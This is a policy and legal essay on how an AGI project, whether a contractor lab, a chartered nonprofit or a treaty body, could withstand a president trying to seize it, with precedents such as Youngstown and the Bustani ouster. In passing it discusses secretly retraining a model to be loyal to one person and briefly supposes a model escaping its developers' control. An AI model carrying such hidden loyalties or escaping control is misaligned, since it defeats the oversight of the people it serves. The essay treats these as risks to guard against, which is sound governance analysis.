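|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | 1 of 25 in 2025 | 61 percent at first | At most 40 percent |
| Could it decide alone? | No | Yes, on routine matters | No |
| Could it block alone? | Only new members and changes to the convention | Yes | No, if all but three governors agreed |
| Who owns the equipment | CERN | The members jointly | Intelsat |
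| Who runs it | Director-General | COMSAT | Director General, after a transition |

By 1996 COMSAT's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19 percent, still the largest, according to the GAO. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) describes a 2000 law in which the US Congress pressed for Intelsat's full privatization. Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001. Fiber-optic cables and rival satellites had weakened the case for a shared system, and the US government had less reason to support one after the Cold War ended.

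The United States also had power beyond its votes, because Western countries could launch these satellites only on American rockets. In 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, only after the two countries agreed not to use it commercially. A country that controlled the supply of AI chips could impose similar conditions, whatever its share of the votes.

### How Washington removed José Bustani

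The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects countries that have promised to destroy their chemical weapons. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General. In May 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him to leave.

Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, lists the American complaints, which included poor financial management, inspections running at 55 percent of the planned number, and an attempt by Bustani to remove his Australian deputy. In a statement published by the OPCW (2002), the US delegation accused him of "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". Bustani replied that the members had underfunded the organization and that Washington found him too independent. According to the Star-Advertiser's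 *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he and some senior officials believe the real motive was Iraq. Bustani had offered his inspectors for work there, which might have complicated the case for an invasion.

In March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member executive council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion won 17 votes, well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then had the organization call a special session of all member states, where the threshold was lower because only yes and no votes counted. On April 22 they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget and had suggested it might withhold its dues if he stayed, which raised fears that the OPCW would collapse, the Sun Journal reported.

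Bustani would have kept his job under CERN's rule, which requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states. The OPCW had 145 members, so removing him would have taken 97 votes, about twice as many as the United States found. But a stricter voting rule would not have replaced the missing money.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, found the dismissal unlawful. The judges reasoned that a head who served at the members' unlimited discretion would be exposed to political pressure. They accepted that members could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and 50,000 euros in further damages.

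By then the OPCW had a new head, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, whom its members had chosen in July 2002 (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). Bustani did not ask for his job back. The United States had achieved its aim, and the organization paid the damages. A treaty for an AGI project could do better by stating the grounds for dismissal and keeping the head in office until a tribunal has ruled.

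### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offenses. The United States never joined, so it has no vote and pays no dues. President Trump has instead used sanctions, which freeze a target's property under American control and forbid Americans to do business with it.

An executive order of February 2025 cited the International Criminal Court's investigation of American personnel and its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The US administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, then a growing number of its judges. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of acting against officials whose governments had not consented to the court's jurisdiction (Massoud, 2026, *US sanctions imposed on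 ICC president and senior lawyer*). The court called the measures a "flagrant attack" on its independence (ABC News, 2026, *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*).

On October 9 the State Department sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court, a major escalation described in MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Three of the court's judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the order behind those sanctions. Rubio promised to continue dismantling the court "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

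Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that because of the earlier sanctions, American companies had closed his accounts and banks outside the United States had become wary of him too. The court also decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German product.

The United States objects to the International Criminal Court because the court claims power over Americans even though their country never joined. That objection would not apply to an AI laboratory, which would prosecute nobody. But American sanctions would hurt a laboratory more than they hurt the court, whose judges can write opinions on ordinary computers. An AGI project would need a steady supply of advanced chips, most of which American companies design.

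### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. In 1978 President Carter announced the end of a defense treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without a majority opinion. Four justices considered the dispute a political question for Congress and the president, and a fifth thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Presidents have since withdrawn the United States from several treaties without asking Congress.

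A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but nobody has tested it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2020 that Congress could not even require the president to notify lawmakers before leaving a treaty on observation flights. A president who ignored the NATO law would have a weaker legal case than Carter did, because Congress has forbidden withdrawal, but a court might still refuse to hear the case.

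On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations system. The list included the main UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The order told agencies to stop taking part in the bodies or funding them as far as the law allowed, so American funding could end before a formal exit took effect.

Two weeks later the United States left the World Health Organization. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country first paid what it owed for that year. The administration gave the notice but left about $260 million in dues unpaid. The condition had no practical effect because nobody could force the United States to stay.

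Intelsat's 1964 agreement let a member leave three months after giving notice. A CERN member has to wait until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so a notice given in March 2027 would take effect at the end of 2028. For an AGI project, a long notice period would matter less than what happens to any computers and model weights on the departing member's territory. The treaty would have to require that these be removed or destroyed before the exit took effect, and the other members would need a way to do this themselves.

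### What a host state can do

The country that hosts a treaty organization can control its access to visas, roads, electricity and data cables. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva within a few weeks. A project with several gigawatts of computing equipment could not move that quickly.

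A 1945 American statute makes the property of designated international organizations immune from search, but it lets the president limit or withdraw that immunity by executive order. President Reagan withheld it from Interpol, the international police organization, in 1983, and President Obama granted it in 2009. The drafters of an AGI treaty could put the organization's immunities in the treaty itself and ask Congress to write them into a separate law, so that a president could not lawfully cancel them by executive order alone.

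Such a law would not physically stop soldiers. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice, which has no police, ordered Iran to release the hostages. Iran held most of them until January 1981, when it reached a settlement with the United States. CERN's convention sends disputes between members to the same court.

A project can reduce the risk of seizure by a host government by spreading its equipment across countries. CERN's largest accelerator runs under both France and Switzerland, so neither country could take over the whole machine. AI computers are easier to divide between countries, but each part may still be useful by itself. A government that seized half of a very large computing network would have enough computing power to run a captured model. The US president may have emergency powers to seize computers within the United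 States, which is a separate problem.

### Plans for an international AGI project

Forethought published the most detailed plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in January 2026. It calls the proposal tentative and expects many specifics to be wrong. It defines AGI strictly, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan has two main aims. The first is to give one project at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that its leaders can slow down at dangerous moments. The second is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability.

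The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train large models elsewhere. One or more existing AI companies would do the development under contract. The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, except that companies would have none.

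Suppose the president wanted the project's model to obey the White House. Choosing whom the model serves is a major decision, so it would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52 of the 100 votes. Even with the support of every other founder, it would have only 67, just over two-thirds, so a few determined allies could probably block the proposal.

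If companies without votes bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only check would then be the founders' separate consent, which the plain-English draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out. A final treaty should include that consent and fix each country's percentage of the votes.

The United States could make most other decisions alone. The list of major decisions does not include appointing or dismissing the project's head, so the president's delegate, who would hold a simple majority, might be able to do both. The Intelsat treaty of 1971, which let the board dismiss the organization's head only for cause, would be a better model on this point.

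Half of the computers would be outside the United States. Leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures address an American takeover more directly than the voting rules do. They are weaker once a model is running, because its weights must then be usable inside a data center that some country controls. If any one founder could use the switches alone, it could also threaten to stop the project for its own ends.

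*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a more centralized plan. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work, contribute to a highly secure facility devoted to safety, and share the benefits equitably. The paper does not address whether governments would accept the ban. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a public appeal for MAGIC, compared it to CERN because it would move AGI from private firms to an international organization.

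Other plans for a "CERN for AI" resemble CERN more closely. Most of their European supporters want a large public laboratory that gives researchers the computers and staff they lack, and do not propose a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also argues for joint development. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Holger Hoos, a longtime advocate of a European CERN for AI.

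Official steps have been much more modest. In February 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared a plan for large shared computing centers to a CERN for AI. In January 2026 European governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing body so that it could help build the centers. The next month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States opposed, to appoint a panel of 40 experts to assess the science of AI. The panel can advise governments but has no laboratory and no authority over AI models.

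### Speed, secrecy, China and concentration

Forethought accepts that an international project would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind its rivals or make worse decisions. In the project's defense, it points out that the Intelsat agreement took only two years from the American law to the signing. The founding group was small, the Europeans negotiated together, and the interim form let everyone postpone the hardest questions. But full global coverage took another five years, and AI companies now release new generations of models every few months, so governments would have to draft most of the treaty before a crisis made them want it.

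Interim terms might also suit AGI less well than satellites. In 1964 every country expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up future influence it expected to lose anyway. If a lead in AI grew over time, as it might once AI did the research, the leading country would have less reason to honor a promise to renegotiate.

More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the weights. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multilateral project could keep the technology from spreading, and thought this might be enough reason to reject the idea. Forethought would address this by giving full technical access only to a few founders, five of which already share intelligence. That would help, but American export rules kept some military satellite technology even from Intelsat, and AGI would have far more military uses. Allies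 with votes but no access to the model would have to rely on American engineers to tell them what it does.

Excluding China might drive it to race against the project, but including it would mean sharing decisions with the country whose spies the founders fear most. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Countries that did not join would still receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they did not train large models. China would have little reason to trust that promise once the members had a monopoly. CERN worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War, but its research was open and had no military purpose. Even so, it ended its agreements with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

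The objection about concentration applies even if the treaty works as planned. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that other countries can restrain a leading state by threatening war or withholding the materials and machines for making chips. A consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would leave fewer countries able to make such threats. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. This is a good reason to expect the founders to protect one another from a coup in Washington, but they would have less reason to protect countries outside the project, which would have no vote and few chipmaking supplies to withhold.

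## How would an AGI project in each form withstand a determined president?

A president could take over a contractor-run laboratory within months, mostly by lawful means. A chartered nonprofit that owned its models would be harder to command, but the president could cut off much of its income. A treaty organization could lose its computers in the United States but keep those abroad. Nobody has built any of these projects, so these judgments rest on how courts, contractors and treaty bodies have behaved in similar disputes.

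The three designs are:

- **A, a contractor-run laboratory.** The Energy Department owns the computers and the model weights, and a group of universities runs the laboratory under contract.
- **B, a chartered nonprofit.** Ten universities and five companies own it and elect its board. It owns its computers and weights, licenses nobody, and sells the use of its models. An inspector who works for Congress, as the GAO does, holds a copy of each model and publishes reports.
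- **C, a treaty organization.** It has nine member states and three computing sites, one in the United States and two abroad. Each member has one vote, and dismissing the head takes six of the nine.

Suppose a president wants a model that serves only the White House. The president will test the limits of the law but will not openly defy the Supreme Court.

| Move | A: laboratory | B: nonprofit | C: treaty organization |
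|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | Likely to work in weeks, because the department can have the director taken off the work | Fails, because only the board can dismiss the director | Fails unless five other members agree |
| Order a secret model loyal to one person | Could work, because the government owns the weights and a small team could alter a copy | Fails as an order, though a recruited insider might do it | Fails as an order, with the same risk from insiders |
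| Withhold money | Works unless Congress insists on the funding, and the department still sets the tasks | Hurts in proportion to federal sales and grants | Hurts, though other members could cover unpaid dues |
| Revoke clearances or classify the work | Works almost at once, and courts rarely intervene | Mostly fails while the work involves no government secrets | Affects only work that uses American secrets |
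| Seize the site or weights | No seizure is necessary, because the government owns both | Probably unlawful without a statute, but copying could finish before a court ruled | Works physically at the American site only |
| Replace appointees over years | Works, through approval of directors and new contracts | Works indirectly, through pressure on the owners and the choice of inspector | Slow, because other governments must help |

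### Changing the people in charge

In design A, the department would have to claim that the director's performance was seriously deficient. The universities could contest that, but the same department grades their work and decides whether to extend their contract, so they would probably replace the director with someone more agreeable.

Design B has no presidential appointees on its board, but its owners have interests a president can threaten. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard, and a federal judge ruled the cuts unlawful that September. Before that ruling, Columbia, which had also lost grants, agreed to pay more than $200 million and accept conditions. Neither dispute concerned a board seat, but the ten universities all depend on federal grants, so a president could influence all their votes by threatening that funding.

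The inspector is another weak point. If the Comptroller General inspected the models, a president's ally in that post could stop looking for hidden loyalties in them, but could not change the models.

A president has only one of the nine votes in design C. The American campaign against José Bustani at the chemical weapons organization shows how a large contributor can win other members' votes. Over several years, a president could also offer trade deals or military help to governments that voted as he or she wanted.

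### A secret order

In design A, the energy secretary could add the task to the laboratory's yearly work plan under a harmless description, but that would expose it to many scientists, any of whom might refuse or report it. A president would do better to have a few trusted engineers copy the weights, which the government owns, and alter the copy elsewhere. Altering a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one, and AI systems could do much of the work.

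Congress could make it a crime to train any government model to favor an individual. *Slaughter* would not obviously prevent this, because such a law would limit what officials may do without limiting the president's power to dismiss them.

Punishment for violating the ban would be uncertain because the Justice Department answers to the president, the president can pardon federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The ban would still give an engineer a lawful reason to refuse and an inspector something specific to look for.

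Design B is exposed if it delivers weights to its customers, because a military customer could alter its copy without telling the nonprofit. Running every model on the nonprofit's servers would prevent this, but commanders would object that the nonprofit could switch the model off. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The nonprofit might have to give up either the military's business or control of a copy.

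### Money and permission to sell

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the closest test so far of how design B would fare under financial pressure. The government did more than end its own contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products permanently. They also barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. The court called the record behind these measures "slim".

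Judge Rita Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but the appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower exclusion from military contracts. Anthropic said it had lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Reuters. The rulings suggest that a president can stop the military from buying a model after a dispute over its limits, but will have more trouble organizing a boycott by everyone else.

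A president might also control whom the nonprofit could sell to. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had not published it. Under such a system, a president could delay the nonprofit's products without changing its budget, and the nonprofit would find it hard to challenge a decision in court without seeing the rules.

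### Clearances after *Egan*

Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for that denial. Courts normally presume that people can appeal an agency's decision, but the Court wrote, in a passage quoted on the Fed Circuit Blog's page about the case, that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security".

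Officials often cite *Egan* as proof that the president has unchecked power over secrets. Fisher (2009) objected in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the president's constitutional powers. His reading would let Congress create an appeal for scientists at an AGI project. The Court also allowed for cases in which Congress had provided otherwise.

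The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls it "a recurring source of confusion" whether courts may hear claims that denying a security clearance violated someone's constitutional rights. A scientist in design A who lost a clearance for refusing an order would therefore face a long and uncertain case, and could not enter the laboratory in the meantime.

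Design B avoids most of this if it accepts no secret work. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a president cannot simply classify a private laboratory's research. The Atomic Energy Act goes further and covers data on nuclear weapons design no matter who produces it. A president could ask Congress for a similar law on AI, or use export rules to restrict where the nonprofit sends its weights and which foreign scientists may work on them.

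Security can also bring the government into a private project. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must take responsibility for securing leading AI laboratories and not leave it to business. The risk of foreign theft is a good reason to do so. But an agency that vetted the nonprofit's staff could exclude critics, and federal guards at its computing center would already be inside if a president ordered a seizure.

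### Youngstown and the power to seize

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers announced a nationwide strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. On April 8, hours before the strike was due, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

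Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president needed authority from the Constitution or a statute and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to keep factories running.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He described three situations:

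1. A president who acts with Congress's approval has the most power.
2. If Congress has been silent, the answer depends on events and is hard to predict.
3. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution gives the president exclusive control of the subject.

The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* reproduces Jackson's warning that courts must examine any claim to exclusive control with caution because it threatens "the equilibrium established by our constitutional system". The drafters of design B could use his framework by writing a charter that forbids any seizure of the weights without a new act of Congress. A president who took them anyway would then be in the weakest position under that framework. The president's lawyers would answer that the weights are a weapon and that the commander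 in chief has exclusive control of them. The steel in *Youngstown* was also for weapons, but the lawyers' claim would be stronger here because a steel mill alone could not win a war.

The 1948 draft act lets a president place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorized for the armed forces alone, and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses. Truman had not met the law's conditions when he seized the steel mills. Nobody knows whether a court would treat model weights as "articles or materials", so a charter should settle the question.

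### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. The act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president can still use the act to require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers'.

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined the demands Hegseth might make. Priority access to a model the company already sells would be easy to defend. An order to supply the model without the company's limits on its use would be more doubtful. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the company could reply that it offers no such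 product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording favors the government on this point.

Forcing a company to retrain its model would be harder to justify. The retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly require a company to make things it does not ordinarily supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, although courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression. Demanding that the model be loyal to one person would be even harder to justify, because the government would have to explain how that loyalty promotes national defense.

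The threat can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The nonprofit's 15 owners might disagree about whether to risk refusing.

For design C, the act matters most because it gives the president power over suppliers. A president could order American chip companies to fill the government's orders first, which would delay the treaty organization's. To keep working through the delay, the members would need stored chips or a supplier outside the United States.

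These powers are temporary. A draft stopgap funding law moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the stopgap law in early September. A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but let presidents set priorities only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The new limit would be modest, since the president declares national emergencies.

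### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or restrict transactions with a foreign connection after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs, but a president can still use it to freeze property and forbid dealings.

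The act gives a president little power over design B if all its owners are American. Including foreign universities would make the board less dependent on federal grants, but their share in the nonprofit could give a president grounds to use the act against it.

Because Design C has foreign owners by definition, a president could declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, freeze the project's American bank accounts and forbid American companies to supply it, much as the administration did to the International Criminal Court. Freezing property does not by itself transfer it to the government, and the act allows outright confiscation only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack. But in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government move frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. A president's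 lawyers would cite that case to justify moving weights or computers from the American site. Congress could end the emergency only by a resolution that the president could veto.

### How quickly a court could act

Recent cases and *Youngstown* show how long people wait for a judge. The times below run from the government's action.

| Dispute | First order against the government | What followed |
|---|---|---|
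| Steel mills, 1952 | 22 days | An appeals court suspended the order the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled after 55 days |
| Lisa Cook, 2025 | 15 days | Cook stayed in office while the Supreme Court considered the case |
| Shira Perlmutter, 2025 | 4 months | An appeals court reversed a trial judge who had refused to help her |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | 27 days | The judge gave a final ruling for Anthropic in August |
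| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | None | The court upheld the military exclusion after about 7 months |

A judge can issue a temporary order within days, or within hours in an extreme case, but may decline to interfere in wartime. When the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the action against Anthropic in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A president who seized the nonprofit's model during a war would also argue against judicial management of military technology during a conflict.

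The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which a connection that carries ten gigabits per second can copy in about 13 minutes. A court can make sure that officials return a seized steel mill, but not that they have deleted every copy of a model.

Computing centers are much harder to move or hide. The largest ones draw as much electricity as a city and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A president could easily find the nonprofit's computers, but Congress and foreign governments could also see a large new government center. A secret, altered copy of the model that served a few advisers could stay hidden, because it might need only a small part of an existing building, but enough copies to replace an army's staff or a civil service would be much harder to conceal.

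The number of people involved also affects what a court can do. The steel companies won an order against Sawyer, not Truman, because judges usually restrain the officials who carry out a president's decision. Sawyer obeyed, and Truman gave back the mills. A president who used AI systems to carry out decisions would need fewer such officials, and a court might not learn whom to restrain.

For now, a seized laboratory would depend on its staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, draws on the writer's experience as an engineer at a leading AI company. The essay assumes that a determined government can always change the rules, but points out that these laboratories are "not steel foundries", which the government could order to keep producing. If the researchers left, a president would have the current model but might fall behind on the next.

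### Splitting weights, computers and permission

The best way to win time for a court is to make sure that no single seizure yields a usable model. A project can encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a designer can require any three of five holders to act together:

1. The designer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key.
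2. Each holder gets one other point on the curve.
3. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key.
4. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both of them. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with a fixed range of whole numbers, so that this holds exactly.)

The number of keys required involves a trade-off. With five holders:

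| Keys required | Holders a president must win over | Holders who can block a proper use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Protection from the president depends on who holds the keys as well as how many holders there are. Suppose the five key holders are the energy secretary, the laboratory's operator, a private university trust, a federal judge and an allied government. The president commands the secretary and can threaten the operator's contract, so under a three-key rule the White House may need only one more holder. A four-key rule would raise that to two, but it would also let any two holders block an urgent repair.

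American law also limits who can hold a key. Members of Congress and their agents cannot veto an executive decision, which rules out the GAO. A judge is more promising, since federal judges already approve secret surveillance under a 1978 law. A judge could similarly check whether a request to copy the weights or change whose instructions the model follows met conditions in a statute.

In design A, a private trustee would have a weak case for withholding a key, because the weights belong to the government and a refusal would look like a private veto over public business. In design B, the key holders protect the nonprofit's own property, which an owner may normally refuse to hand over. In design C, the treaty can assign keys to the member states. Splitting the key is therefore hardest to defend in design A, which needs it most because it is less able than the other two to resist a president.

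Keys do not protect a running model, so a project could add chips that run only models that several holders have approved with digital signatures. A government that captured a site would have to defeat or replace those controls. Skilled engineers with physical access to the hardware might be able to do so, and a president could press the American company that designed the chips to help.

Dividing the computers among several sites would slow anyone who seized one site and tried to train a successor model. If training takes 100 days on three equal sites, it would take about 300 days on one, which would give Congress or other treaty members time to notice and respond. Dividing the computers would do little to stop someone from altering a captured model, since that takes only a fraction of one site's computing power.

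In practice, design A gains the most from a split, if a court accepts the split. The energy secretary could still replace the director and cancel the research, but could no longer copy a working model by giving an order to one department. In design B, placing some keys with owners that take no federal money would make pressuring the other owners less useful. In design C, the foreign members could withhold their keys after an American seizure and continue with a copy abroad.

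### A director nobody can stop

Every protection against the president could also protect a director who wanted the model for personal use. The president's formal power to dismiss might not stop such a director. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. Any president could have fired him, but several feared what he knew about them and other politicians. Congress later limited FBI directors to ten years. A director with private use of an advanced AI could gather more damaging information than Hoover did, and much faster.

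A board can also have the legal power to dismiss a director but be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days with a mostly new board. The staff may have been right about the dispute, but the episode showed that a board depends on people who will keep working after its decision. A director whose research was done by AI systems that obeyed only that director would not need human supporters to resist the board.

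Design B is most at risk, because no elected official can remove its head and its owners may prefer a head who makes money. Design C's head could be equally secure if four of the nine governments gained from keeping that person. Design A has an advantage here because the president controls it.

A charter can reduce the danger without giving the post to the president. It could set a single term of six or seven years, let a simple majority of the board dismiss the director, and forbid the director to hold any key. The people who train a model should not also approve it for use. Congress could also reserve the right to amend the charter. The inspector would need the right to report directly to Congress and the public, because a board that meets four times a year could be the last to learn what its laboratory had built.

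### Giving the president a check

There is a good case for giving an elected president some authority over all three designs. A model might escape its developers' control or help an enemy carry out an attack, and someone would have to act within hours. A board of universities might hesitate to halt a profitable product, and nine governments might disagree. A president also answers to voters, unlike a board.

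That argument supports a power to stop the project more strongly than a power to redirect it. A law could let the president alone order a pause in training or shut down a dangerous model, while requiring several holders to agree before anyone copied the weights, changed whom the model obeyed or removed a safety limit. The board and a judge could each have a separate power to pause, so that all three could check one another but none could use the model alone.

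A president could also abuse the power to stop a model, for example by switching off the systems that Congress used to investigate the White House while leaving those of the armed forces running. To guard against this, the pause could apply to every copy of a model, including the president's own, and end after 14 days unless a court or the key holders extended it.

Deadlines of this kind have a poor record in foreign policy. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorized hostilities after 60 days, or 90 with an extension. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were not "hostilities". A pause on an AI model would be easier to end if the key holders could restart it without the president's cooperation when the time ran out. But they would need working computers and electricity, and at an American site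 the president could still send people to turn off the power.
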